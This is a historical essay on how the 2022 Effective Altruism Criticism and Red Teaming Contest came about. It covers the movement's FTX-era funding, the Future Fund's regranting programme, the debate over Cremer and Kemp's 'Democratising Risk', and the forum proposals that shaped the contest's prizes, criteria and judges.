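# How the 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest came about

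## Effective altruism and its new money, 2021 to early 2022

The EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest was a 2022 writing competition that offered at least $100,000 for the best criticism of effective altruism's ideas and institutions. Three people from inside the movement ran it: Lizka Vaintrob of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Teperowski Monrad. They pre-announced it on 25 March and opened it on 1 June. The movement was richer than it had ever been, and its members were beginning to argue about how the wealth might affect them.

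Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. It took shape around 2010, partly in Oxford, and many of its early members gave a share of their income to well-tested charities in poor countries. Over the next decade, many of them adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Their usual examples are engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

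The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity, supports the community and runs the EA Forum, a public discussion site where members post essays, announce projects and vote on each other's contributions. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the movement's largest grantmaker before 2022. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

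Red teaming means looking for the strongest reasonable case against a plan or idea, whatever one's own view of it. The term appears to come from the United States military, where a "red team" played the enemy in exercises against a "blue team" playing the American side, so that commanders could find their weak points and plan countermeasures. People in information security and intelligence analysis later adopted it. Within EA, a red team looks for errors in widely held or prestigious views, such as those about the value of a particular cause or organisation.

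### How much money there was

In July 2021, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in its *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that about $46 billion was committed to effective altruism. He warned that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. The money was committed only in a loose sense, since most of it was the paper wealth of people who had said they would give it away. Moskovitz's fortune accounted for $22.5 billion. Another $16.5 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had not existed in 2015. Todd based the value of their stakes largely on a private funding round that same month. These two sources made up about 85% of the total.

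Todd guessed that the equivalent figure for 2015 was $10 billion. Actual giving had grown more slowly, to around $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the stock. The number of people had grown more slowly too, to about 7,400 active members. Todd called the resulting gap a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with some admittedly half-invented numbers. Suppose that EA donors want to employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each, and that their capital yields 2% a year for ever:

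- In 2015, 2,500 members would cost $75 million a year, and $10 billion would yield $200 million. The overhang is $125 million a year.
- In 2021, 7,500 members would cost $225 million a year, and $50 billion would yield $1 billion. The overhang is $775 million a year.

On this view, the movement was short of people who could think of good ways to spend large sums, run big projects or judge grant applications. In a talk that October, *The growth of effective altruism* (2021), Todd argued that the movement should therefore be more ambitious.

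Todd had also seen that the total was fragile. 80,000 Hours cautioned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash and that the founders could not sell much of their stake without driving down the price. Todd therefore advised smaller EA donors to hold assets that did not rise and fall with Facebook or cryptocurrency. Ozden (2022) reported in *Some thoughts on recent effective altruism funding* that by March 2022 Moskovitz's fortune had dropped to $13 billion and Bankman-Fried's had climbed to $24.5 billion, so FTX money might well be the movement's largest source of funding from then on.

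### The Future Fund and its regrantors

The FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund on 28 February 2022 to support projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. Bankman-Fried was the main donor. Nick Beckstead ran the fund, with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, on the team. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give $1 billion. For comparison, Ozden estimated all of the movement's longtermist giving in 2019 at about $118 million.

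A staff of four cannot vet hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of projects by the usual methods, and the fund said its main aim for 2022 was to test new ways of giving at scale. It began with an open call for applications and a regranting programme, which gave chosen individuals budgets from which they could recommend grants on the fund's behalf. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) wrote in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* that they hoped to find opportunities that large funders do not hear about.

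The fund invited a first cohort of 21 regrantors and let other people apply by recommending a grant and filling in a short form. In early April it expanded the scheme to more than 100 regrantors, plus a smaller group who could recommend grants but had no budget of their own. Each regrantor had about six months to use the money. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead first described budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars. The minimum later fell to $100,000, and more budgets were near the bottom of the range than the top.

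A regrantor then found a person or project, handled all the discussions and sent in a recommendation. The fund's staff largely deferred to the regrantor on the merits. They screened for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the foundation's charitable status, usually answered within 72 hours, and paid the grantee directly. Regrantors could back people they knew if they disclosed any conflict. They earned a fee that depended on the volume and quality of their grants, and in part on whether the fund later financed the same projects itself. Those who used their budgets well could get larger ones. When a Forum user asked who the regrantors were, Aschenbrenner replied that the fund had no plans to publish the list for now.

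At the end of June the Future Fund (2022) gave its first public account of the results:

| Channel | Grants and investments | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million |
| Open call (over 1,700 applications) | 69 | $26 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million |

The fund had passed its minimum for the year within about four months. Regrantors made nearly two-thirds of the grants but gave out less than a quarter of the money, and more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. Effective altruism itself received the most money of any subject, $34 million, ahead of biological risks and AI. One regrant of $100,000 supplied the prize money for the criticism contest.

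The fund was happiest with regranting, which took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. It also liked how the programme affected people's thinking, because it thought members of the community did better to ask what concrete things they could make happen than to dwell on abstract questions about what EA should do. That was a slightly odd view for the funder of a contest in which people would spend a good deal of effort on such abstract questions, although the fund's description of that grant asked for "action oriented" critiques.

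### Prizes for ideas

On the day it launched, the Future Fund also offered $5,000 for any new project idea good enough to add to the list on its website, with a deadline one week later. One of the two reasons it gave in its competition announcement (2022) was to experiment with prizes.

The fund received nearly 1,000 entries, about twice as many as it had expected, and the announcement drew more than twice as many comments as any earlier post on the EA Forum. Six ideas won $5,000 each and fifteen more won $1,000 each, as Beckstead (2022) announced in *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*. The fund gave a further $5,000 to Fin Moorhouse for a separate list of projects he had published. The fund announced the awards on 24 March, one day before Moorhouse and his two colleagues pre-announced their own prize contest.

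The competition succeeded in getting people to write, but it was a rather poor way to find new ideas. Beckstead reported, with some surprise, that no entry had seemed good enough to earn more than the standard $5,000. The fund's staff already knew most of the ideas they liked, and the entries helped chiefly by reminding them of something or explaining it clearly. Judging the entries took a lot of work. By June the fund had concluded that the competition yielded less useful information than it had hoped.

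One reader compared the awards with the Forum's votes and reported, in a comment under the Future Fund's announcement, that none of the winning entries posted in public had been among the 75 most popular. Votes are a crude measure because early entries had longer to collect them, but the judges and the voters evidently wanted different things. The most popular entry, at least for a time, was a proposal to pay for retrospective evaluations of EA grants, which won $1,000. Its author complained that funders were spending over $100 million a year on longtermist causes and very little on checking whether past grants had been any good.

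### The argument about spending

The best-remembered posts from the 2022 debate about money appeared after 25 March, so they cannot have prompted the contest. Ozden's March post probably came before the contest, since a reader's comment beneath it refers to the end of that month as still to come. Ozden, who had founded a research group called Social Change Lab, welcomed the new funds but expected side effects. Donors with this much money, he thought, could pull a whole field towards their own theory of what works. Grantees also commonly feared losing their funding if they disagreed with their funders, and Ozden thought this could push people into poor or even harmful projects for the sake of a stable salary. The fear persisted even though, as he noted, EA funders had said they were very much in favour of paying for critiques.

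Nathan Young, a frequent writer on the Forum, posted *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022) at about the time of the pre-announcement, probably just after it, since one reply is dated 31 March. Young had seen little evidence that the main funds had lowered their standards, but suspected that a typical member could now get $10,000 more easily than a year before, and worried that outsiders would come to see EA as full of grifters. In April a user called CitizenTen went further in "The Vultures Are Circling", which described people boasting online that they had only pretended to care about a cause to get a grant. These reports were anecdotal, and nobody offered a count of such cases. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025), which looks back at the debate, quotes CitizenTen's description at length.

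Rosenfeld (2022) stated the worry most carefully, on 12 April, in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*. Rosenfeld began by saying that the spending was probably a very good thing overall, but argued that it was bad for optics because flights, retreats and free dinners looked wasteful and self-serving, and put off potential recruits who dislike waste. Rosenfeld credited the point about recruits partly to Joshua Monrad, one of the contest's three organisers.

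The effect on epistemics, or how well people reason, was a more serious problem. Rosenfeld imagined a first-year student who gets interested in EA through a free book, then learns that anyone who starts a longtermist group at university can get paid for it and flown to conferences. That student might not look hard for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met several group organisers who were not convinced of longtermism but followed the money anyway. If money sways members' judgement like this, a few grantmakers end up thinking for everyone, in the area of EA where it takes longest to find out whether they were right. Rosenfeld called the funding of criticism "a great start", but added that people with grants might still feel they were expected to agree.

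Some readers replied that thrift also gives a bad impression. One recalled doubting, as a newcomer, whether people who would not pay for obviously useful things took their ideals seriously.

MacAskill's answer, *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), followed on 10 May. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he was also defending a fund whose team he belonged to. He recalled that in 2013 CEA had rented a badly lit basement room under an estate agent's and offered starting salaries of £15,000. Such frugality had suited a movement with little money. He recommended "judicious ambition" now that EA could fail either by commission, through extravagance, bad projects or damage to its culture, or by omission, by being too timid to use the money at all. He thought omission more likely, partly because critics go after people who do things badly but hardly ever go after people who do nothing.

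As part of his case, he imagined a donor making 100 grants of $100,000 each, 99 of which achieve nothing. The last one uncovers a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the next best use of the money. The donor has spent $10 million and gained the equivalent of $20 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on somebody noticing which grants failed and on the failures doing no harm. The critics doubted that these conditions would hold.

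On dependence, MacAskill pointed to the regranting programme, which let someone with an unorthodox idea approach many people with different outlooks instead of one. The regrantors did judge independently, but they all drew on the same few fortunes, and every grant passed through the same office. The fund estimated that about 80% of regranted money had gone to grants it would probably have been happy to make without deferring to anyone. It offered that figure as a sign that little was being wasted, but the figure also suggests that the regrantors' tastes were close to the fund's own. MacAskill acknowledged that total funding could fall a lot within five years, "especially if FTX crashes", but he expected it to grow.

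Oliver Habryka, who led the team behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied the same day that MacAskill had missed the largest danger, which was that easy money would reward deception and attract people who were good at it. He thought that within five years many of EA's leaders might each have somebody whose full-time job was working out how to get money, power or status from them, and that old members would no longer be able to tell why new ones had joined.

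These exchanges came too late to have prompted the proposal for a criticism contest, but the worries were older than the posts. MacAskill said his had built up over 14 months of conversations. The remedies he suggested, three weeks before the contest opened, included more research that "critically engages with views that are widely held within the community".

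## "Democratising Risk" and the offers to fund criticism, December 2021

MacAskill had offered to pay for such research more than four months earlier, in a December 2021 comment on the EA Forum. He was commenting on a post by Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cremer and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had just published a long paper about what they thought was wrong with their own field. The post described how colleagues had treated them while they were writing the paper.

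The two authors were insiders, and their institutes relied on the kind of donor their paper discussed. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given the Oxford institute more than $14 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire, had co-founded the Cambridge one.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that one cluster of ideas had dominated the study of existential risk since the philosopher Nick Bostrom began to define its terms in 2002. They called it the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three beliefs:

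- **Transhumanism:** there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the present human form, such as enhanced bodies or digital minds.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total, so extra happy people make an outcome better, whoever they are and whenever they live.
- **Strong longtermism:** in at least some situations, people ought to do whatever they expect to be best for the very long run.

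Someone who holds all three will think that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent this. Cremer and Kemp were describing an ideal type, so they did not claim that every author in the field accepts every part. This makes their target rather hard to define, and some of their reviewers denied that it existed.

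Their main complaint was that moral values enter the analysis of risk through its definitions. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers anything that would permanently keep humanity from "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. By that definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp suspected that few people would put those two outcomes in the same class. They had only indirect evidence for this, such as a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They argued that it is risky to rely on a single unusual view when nobody knows which moral theory is right, but they did not claim that an unpopular view must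 be false.

Later definitions look more neutral. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential. He leaves the content of that potential to a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion that humanity would hold once it was safe. Cremer and Kemp thought this was the wrong way round, because nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without some idea of what it consists of. In the meantime, they argued, researchers will fill the gap with their own values, perhaps without noticing. This is probably the paper's best argument, although it has less force for extinction, which they conceded almost everyone would want to avoid. They also complained that journalists keep reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as if it were a chance of extinction. In a footnote, they credited that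 point to Joshua Monrad, who later became one of the contest's organisers.

They therefore wanted to separate the science from the ethics. Researchers could use ordinary risk analysis to study what causes global catastrophes and what makes extinction more likely, while others debated how bad extinction would be and which future societies would be good.

"Democratising Risk" also argued that the risk analysis itself needed improvement. Most books on the subject pick a few hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI and asteroids, and ask whether each could kill everyone. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also looks at how exposed and vulnerable people are to a hazard, and at the harm their response might do. Spraying aerosols into the stratosphere to cool the planet, for example, does not look like a global threat on its own, but temperatures would rise sharply if a nuclear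 war stopped the spraying for a long time.

Cremer and Kemp were just as wary of expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. They cited a calculation in which Bostrom assumes a 1% chance that 10^54 people will come to exist, which makes the expected number 10^52. Lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, would then be worth 10^32 lives. Almost any harm to people alive today looks small beside that, and nobody can check the inputs. Cremer and Kemp suggested that the field might ignore risks below some threshold of plausibility. One reader replied that a threshold causes problems too, since the chance of a single vote deciding an election is also tiny. The reader added that Bostrom and like-minded researchers had been the first to write about the difficulty.

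### How the field could add to the danger

Cremer and Kemp argued that the worst outcome would be for existential risk research to make a catastrophe more likely. They had both technology and politics in mind.

Researchers who take the techno-utopian approach think that most of the risk in the coming century comes from new technologies, and very little from nature. They seldom recommend stopping those technologies, because they think a halt is infeasible and because, on Bostrom's definition, a permanent halt would itself be a catastrophe. Many prefer "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubted that anyone could tell years in advance which technologies were which, and did not see why such fine control would be easier than a ban. They pointed out that a 1976 convention against the military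 use of weather modification seems to have curtailed research on it.

Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept, and extinction is about as large an emergency as anyone could invoke. Cremer and Kemp were particularly worried by Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention will destroy civilisation by default. Bostrom describes worldwide surveillance that might prevent this, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. A commenter on the Forum objected that Bostrom had not said the hypothesis was true and had discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer answered that what mattered was how readers would take the idea, and that Bostrom had published it in a policy journal under a box headed "Policy Implications". Her point about influence is fair, but "Democratising Risk" describes Bostrom as arguing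 that such surveillance is needed, and leaves the milder reading to a footnote.

"Democratising Risk" proposed more democracy as a remedy. It called for citizens' assemblies to deliberate on the futures people prefer and to approve policies for reducing risk, and for a field less dominated by analytic moral philosophers. Part of the case was moral, since everyone has a stake in human survival. The paper also argued that voters are often more cautious than their governments, and that diverse groups reason better. For the last claim, it relied on work by Hong and Page, who used theory and computer models to show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a uniform group of individually better ones.

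That result is weak evidence about forecasting catastrophes that have never happened. Readers also asked how an assembly would represent people not yet born, and whether the complaint about small, homogeneous groups of experts applied equally to the IPCC, whose methods Cremer and Kemp admired.

### What the authors said about their reception

In her Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer called the paper the most emotionally draining she and Kemp had written. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, including about half whom Cremer and Kemp chose because they expected scepticism. Many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions or a lack of rigour. The two lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish, whether funders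 would drop them and their institutions, and whether the people they criticised would be upset.

The most serious allegation was that some reviewers had tried to prevent publication. Cremer said they were often senior scholars, who said in private that anyone who criticised central figures in EA might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. The same people had told the authors that the community welcomed criticism. This is the authors' account, and they said they did not know whether the fear was warranted. They thought the fear did damage either way, because a field is not free if people in it are afraid to offend a few donors.

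Cremer blamed the movement's structure and thought its members well intentioned. She called on EA to:

- break up its big funding bodies, and depend less on EA money and technology billionaires
- allow some bottom-up control over how money is distributed
- actively fund critical work
- protect whistleblowers
- open up its funding decisions and its leaders' forum, a private meeting of senior figures
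- produce academically credible work and draw on more academic fields
- stop glorifying individual thinkers
- stop classifying everything as an "info hazard", meaning information too dangerous to spread.

One otherwise fairly sympathetic researcher asked who was supposed to break up a private foundation, and how. Donors could much more easily agree to fund critical work, since they wouldn't have to give up any control.

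### The funders' replies

MacAskill wrote that he was sorry to hear what the authors had been through. He was "excited to fund" in-depth "red team" work on the ideas of EA and longtermism, or on the practical conclusions people had drawn from them. He gave an email address for suggestions and promised to consider them, or pass them on to others, by the end of January.

Beckstead, who had been a programme officer at Open Philanthropy and launched the Future Fund two months later, said that criticism like this would not count against anyone in his funding decisions. Someone replying on Open Philanthropy's behalf added that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders had not been speaking for that organisation. The head of EA Funds, whose managers make grants from donations, was also interested in paying for critiques. This was presumably Jonas Vollmer, whose Forum profile lists the job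 as a previous role. Adam Gleave, who also recommended grants, said he would count well-argued criticism of orthodoxy strongly in an applicant's favour.

Gleave's proviso is reasonable but hard to apply. Rubi J. Hudson, who wrote the most prominent criticism of the paper in the thread, said that a field which punishes criticism of its dominant ideas has terrible epistemics, but that funders are right to stop supporting people who consistently argue badly. Funders who hold the dominant ideas themselves will find it hard to tell these cases apart, and rejected applicants may not be able to either. Another reader suggested that if there were more funders and they deferred less to each other, repeated rejection would at least be better evidence that the work was poor.

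The funders' promises were public, so anyone could hold them to those promises, but they did not cover the rest of Cremer's list. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Cremer, who posts on the Forum as CarlaZoeC, recalled in a comment that she had met MacAskill and followed up with concrete steps for testing some of her proposals. He said he was busy and would forward them to his team, and she heard nothing more. She also praised the Future Fund's regranting, although as far as she knew nobody had collected data on how well it worked.

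### The readers' objections

Hudson thought that Cremer and Kemp had taken on too much, and that they often said there was a case against the techno-utopian approach without making it. They did not present the argument for differential technological development, even though they had consulted more than 20 reviewers. Hudson would have preferred a paper on just one of the sections of "Democratising Risk".

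Cremer replied that a critique of a whole approach has to be broad. She and Kemp had meant to list open questions, as a research agenda does, and had taken firm positions on only a few matters, such as diversity and democratic oversight. She added that nobody expected the field's best-known works to answer every objection. Hudson responded that the request had been to address some counterarguments, especially the obvious ones, and this seems right. The paper says "it is unclear why" several times where an opponent would have had something to say. Cremer made a stronger point when she said that differential development had become central to policy advice with little peer-reviewed work to support it.

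Hudson also found the allegations of retaliation vague, and asked what it meant that people had "tried to prevent" publication, whether the threat to funding was real or imagined, and whether any of the criticised authors had taken revenge.

The post answers some of these questions. Cremer did not accuse any funder or criticised author of retaliating, and she said that she and Kemp could not tell whether the threat to their funding was real. By her account, the friendships ended over disagreements about publishing, which is painful but is not punishment. But Hudson was right about the attempts to stop the paper, because Cremer did not say how many people were involved or what they did beyond voicing their fears. In later comments she said someone had told her that the paper would damage an institution, but she refused to name names because she wanted a debate about incentives rather than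 individuals, so readers could not check the allegation. She also said that people in EA had been kind to her since publication. One user defended Cremer and Kemp anonymously, saying that open disagreement would probably ruin any chance of a job or grant from an EA organisation, which is some evidence that the fear was real, though not that it was justified.

It later came out that Emile Torres, by then a fierce public opponent of longtermism, had worked with Kemp on a very early draft, and that Cremer was invited to join the project in December 2020. Some readers wondered whether this explained the hostility. Cremer said that she and Kemp had stopped working with Torres because they wanted a very different tone and content, and that the reviewers who were uneasy about publication had not known about the earlier collaboration.

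Insiders had raised such worries before "Democratising Risk" appeared. In 2020 Cremer had argued on the Forum that effective altruists valued agreement so highly that they risked becoming uniform and deferential. In 2021 Linchuan Zhang, a researcher in the movement, had warned that its members had strong motives to conclude that their own projects were effective. Monrad took up the subject in a January 2022 essay that drew on conversations with Cremer.

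## From red-teaming proposals to the contest rules, June 2021 to June 2022

Monrad's essay came after a more modest call for organised criticism on the EA Forum, which Linchuan Zhang made six months before "Democratising Risk" appeared. Zhang's *Red teaming papers as an EA training exercise?* (2021), a short post of 22 June, suggested that people could get better at research by taking an influential paper or blog post, ideally by someone the movement respects, and trying to find every factual and conceptual mistake in it.

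Zhang thought that a graduate with a decent science degree could certainly do this kind of red teaming, and perhaps a bright school-leaver could too. It would need little help from experienced mentors, who were scarce, so it would suit people with few contacts or who lived in the wrong place. Someone who did it well would understand one subject in depth and have specific reasons to doubt orthodox opinion, instead of a vague sense that it was weird. Suggested targets included Ord's *The Precipice*, Open Philanthropy's reports and the impact assessments of leading EA organisations.

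Zhang also thought that people who set out to find faults might find trivial ones or imagine some. As far as Zhang knew, nobody had produced a really good critique just to produce one. The best examples, such as a critique of the climate charity recommender Giving Green, came mostly from people who wanted to understand a subject and noticed errors on the way. This difficulty applies just as much to a prize contest.

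### Monrad's case for steering

Monrad posted the essay on 9 January 2022 and took its central image from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had compared the world to a ship. In Monrad's version, the ship is effective altruism. Rowing means increasing the movement's power, for instance by recruiting members, raising money or winning allies in government. Steering means questioning and improving its aims and methods, including how it chooses those aims.

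Rowers and steerers fear different kinds of failure. A rower worries that the movement will grow too slowly to prevent a catastrophe, so even a fair criticism can look costly if it puts off recruits. A steerer worries that the movement will grow quickly in the wrong direction, and may welcome a flawed criticism for the part that is right. Monrad thought almost everyone wanted some of both, but gave three reasons for doing more steering:

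- It was neglected. Money and recruits were arriving anyway, and lunchtime talk in the Oxford offices that the Future of Humanity Institute shared with CEA was more often about how to carry out the movement's vision quickly than about whether the vision was right.
- It would be easier early on. A uniform community tends to stay uniform, and it is hard to take back an idea that has already reached the desk of the UN Secretary-General.
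- It would help to keep good people. Monrad knew a handful who had put hundreds of hours into EA causes and then left because they disliked where the movement was going.

Monrad acknowledged that this was mostly one person's impression from one set of offices, and added that from a university campus or from biosecurity, Monrad's own field, the movement seemed badly short of rowers. Zhang agreed with a narrow version of the argument but commented that "steering" may turn out to be less nice than it sounds, since an attempt to steer can be hard to tell from an attempt to stop the ship or start a mutiny. Monrad conceded that the essay was partly a complaint about the current direction.

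Monrad proposed fairly ambitious remedies, including research on how longtermism could do harm, a managed red team of two to four people (perhaps inside CEA), and an annual review of whether anyone had acted on good criticism. Monrad also called for more publicity for the offers of money that MacAskill and the head of EA Funds had made under Cremer's post. The proposal that required the least from existing institutions was to award Forum prizes for the best critical posts.

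Aaron Gertler, who ran the non-technical side of the Forum for CEA, replied that a contest with prizes seemed reasonable and compared it with earlier ones for creative writing and wiki entries. He was about to leave the job, so he added the idea to a long document for his successor and advised Monrad to contact that person too. Monrad promised to do so.

Lizka Vaintrob succeeded him. In *About my job* (2023), she recalled that Gertler invited her to apply while she was working on CEA's events team, and that she started in early 2022. Her introductory post on the Forum, *Hello from the new Content Specialist at CEA*, listed setting up contests among her new duties. She could have learned of the proposal from Gertler's document, from Monrad, or from both.

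### Fellowships and a blueprint for a prize

On 2 February, four other Forum users proposed much the same idea as Zhang, and later credited the earlier post. In *Idea: Red-teaming fellowships*, MaxRa, JasperGo and colleagues (2022) suggested a course for groups of three or four. In their example, the fellows would read about AI governance and autonomous weapons for four weeks, then spend two full days critiquing an imaginary report on why effective altruists should work to ban such weapons. They would write up the results for anyone interested.

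The proposers feared that unconstructive critiques would sour the atmosphere, and that poorly supervised fellows might spread dangerous information. One commenter worried that nobody important would read the results, and suggested choosing topics together with researchers who agreed in advance to give feedback. The blogger Applied Divinity Studies, later one of the contest's judges, wanted to bring in outsiders, such as development economists to assess the charity evaluator GiveWell and anti-capitalist theorists to assess billionaire philanthropy. The organisation Training for Good took up the fellowship idea and scheduled a Red Team Challenge for May, with teams of two to four people each giving about 16 hours. The challenge was separate from the contest, but the contest's organisers invited the teams to enter their work.

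Fin Moorhouse published the most detailed plan for a prize on 13 March. *EA projects I'd like to see* (Moorhouse, 2022) included an entry on funding criticism in its long list, which Moorhouse said was informed by conversations with Monrad. Moorhouse felt unusually free to disagree with people in EA but doubted that this would last without effort. Nobody normally gets paid for pointing out where a project is going wrong. Longtermism had also grown so fast that large projects might rest on a small amount of early research, and a reader who followed the citations back might find little more than guesswork.

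Moorhouse proposed a pool of $20,000 to $150,000, split between several winners, for pieces of 1,000 to 10,000 words that would each take between two and 20 hours. Judges would look for transparent reasoning, novelty, relevance to action and a well-defined scope. One model was a board of people from inside and outside EA. Moorhouse thought it unusually important for the board's decisions to be transparent, so the public should be able to find out who had been turned down, if those applicants wished. A website could also list each criticism, the responses to it and any changes it had caused.

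One reader thought this was a low priority because plenty of clever and motivated people would criticise EA whether or not anyone paid them. Another replied that outsiders with good objections might ignore EA and get on with their own work, and that insiders might keep quiet for fear of becoming unpopular. A third added that critics paid by the movement would be more likely to write for people who already believed in EA.

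This list won Moorhouse $5,000 from the Future Fund. Beckstead said the write-up was impressive, although the ideas were in the wrong format for the fund's website and better suited to the EA community. The award was for the whole list, which also covered book translations and space governance, so it is not evidence that the fund was especially keen on criticism.

### The pre-announcement and its readers

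Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad published *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* on 25 March 2022. They committed to supporting critical work but said they were still settling the details. They hoped for a prize pool of "perhaps up to around $100k" and named no funder. An ideal entry would be critical, important, novel and constructive.

In a footnote, the organisers credited Monrad's essay, Moorhouse's list and Zhang's post. They did not mention "Democratising Risk" there or in the full announcement in June. The documented link between the paper and the contest is Monrad's essay, in which Monrad thanked Cremer for her feedback, praised her earlier argument against uniformity of values and linked to her post about the paper. Cremer and Kemp therefore probably influenced one of the proposals behind the contest, but there is no sign that the organisers launched the contest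 as a reply to them.

The organisers had asked for comments, and several match later changes. Ardenlk, a Forum user, objected on 27 March to the demand that entries be critical. A writer who is unsure whether effective altruists should give much weight to neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem already receives, might conclude after some research that they should, but a prize for criticism gives her a reason to conclude the opposite. Ryan Carey, another user, had "a very similar reaction" and preferred to ask for unbiased questioning, with defences of EA welcome if the evidence supported them.

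Moorhouse replied that they had meant a critical approach, not a negative verdict, and promised to make this clear. They did so in the rules of 1 June, *Announcing a contest*, where Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) wrote that an entry need not disagree with its target, and that they would gladly reward someone who checked a text's arguments and sources and found them sound. This was more a clarification than a reversal, since the March post had already invited minimal-trust investigations. In these, a writer examines a claim while suspending trust in other people's judgement of it, and may well end up agreeing with it.

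The other two matches are looser:

- On 5 April rosehadshar warned that writers might neglect useful but unoriginal work, such as reassessing old research, if they thought they had to be "super original". The June rules described novelty as "great but not always necessary". The March draft had already accepted familiar ideas presented in a new way.
- On 3 April tyleralterman asked for a list of the best existing critiques, so that entrants would not repeat them. Vaintrob and Moorhouse published a guide alongside the rules, with examples of past criticism and advice on how to write more.

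The organisers thanked the many people who commented, but did not say which comment led to which change. Only Moorhouse's promise to Ardenlk directly links a comment to a rule.

Chris Leong pointed out that the more strongly readers disagree with a critic, the more likely they are to think the critic is arguing in bad faith. Every piece has flaws, and they seem more serious to readers who find the work repugnant than to those who think it vital. Moorhouse hoped to define bad faith clearly in the criteria, but Leong doubted that any definition would be free of loopholes. John Halstead suggested commissioning essays from particular philosophers and other thinkers outside EA. The organisers did not adopt this suggestion, but they offered to contact outsiders whom readers wanted to hear from.

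### Prizes, criteria and judges

By June, Vaintrob was helping to run the contest as a CEA employee, Moorhouse was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Monrad worked on biosecurity at Effective Giving. The prize money came through the Future Fund's regranting programme, and CEA provided operational support, such as coordination between judges. Although CEA ran the EA Forum, the organisers stated that the Forum was not sponsoring the prize and was not liable for it.

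Writers could post on the Forum with the contest's tag or use a private form, under their own names or anonymously, until 1 September. The organisers planned to give away the whole $100,000 but did not fix the number of prizes in each tier. One possible division would have been:

| Tier | Prize | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | $20,000 | 2 | $40,000 |
| Runners-up | $5,000 | 8 | $40,000 |
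| Honourable mentions | $1,000 | 20 | $20,000 |
| All tiers | | 30 | $100,000 |

They might award a further $100,000, doubling the total, for outstanding work that seemed likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in effective altruism. The first person to refer a winning piece that its author had not entered could collect 5% of the award, or $1,000 for a piece in the top tier. This bounty gave readers a reason to look for criticism by people who had never heard of the contest.

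A writer who spent 20 hours on an entry, the top of Moorhouse's range, would earn $50 an hour from an honourable mention and nothing if the entry was unsuccessful. Because of this risk, the organisers offered to help find funding in advance for large projects. If they provided the money themselves, they would deduct it from any prize the project later won.

Judges were to ask how far an entry had changed their minds about something important, which included making them much more confident in what they already thought. The rules kept the four criteria from March and added three: entries should be transparent about their methods and confidence, aware of existing replies, and focused on a few arguments. No entry had to meet all seven. Awareness is probably the hardest criterion for an outsider, who may not know where to find existing replies.

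The panel had 13 members, including the three organisers. Four had formal roles at CEA: Vaintrob, Jessica McCurdy, Nicole Ross and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who sat on its board. Zachary Robinson was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, and Moorhouse and a scholar known as TJ were at the Future of Humanity Institute. The others were Monrad, Rebecca Kagan, Charlotte Siegmann, Gavin Leech, Tan Zhi Xuan and Applied Divinity Studies.

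At least two people would read each entry, and no judge could veto a winner. Judges would recuse themselves if a conflict of interest might stop them from being fair, and entrants could ask for particular judges to step aside. The panel would consult specialists on technical entries outside its expertise.

### Reasons for the contest, and limits on it

The organisers' main argument was that good criticism is undersupplied relative to its value. Checking someone else's facts is slow and earns little recognition, and a narrow but useful correction attracts less attention than a sweeping attack.

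Vaintrob and colleagues thought the shortage of criticism was worse for charities. A company that never makes a profit eventually fails, but a charity can keep raising money whether or not it achieves its goals. Evaluators such as GiveWell partly solve this for the charities they study, and Vaintrob and colleagues wanted comparable scrutiny of EA's own organisations, including those whose results are hard to measure. Many of the movement's ideas, particularly the longtermist ones, were also new and untested.

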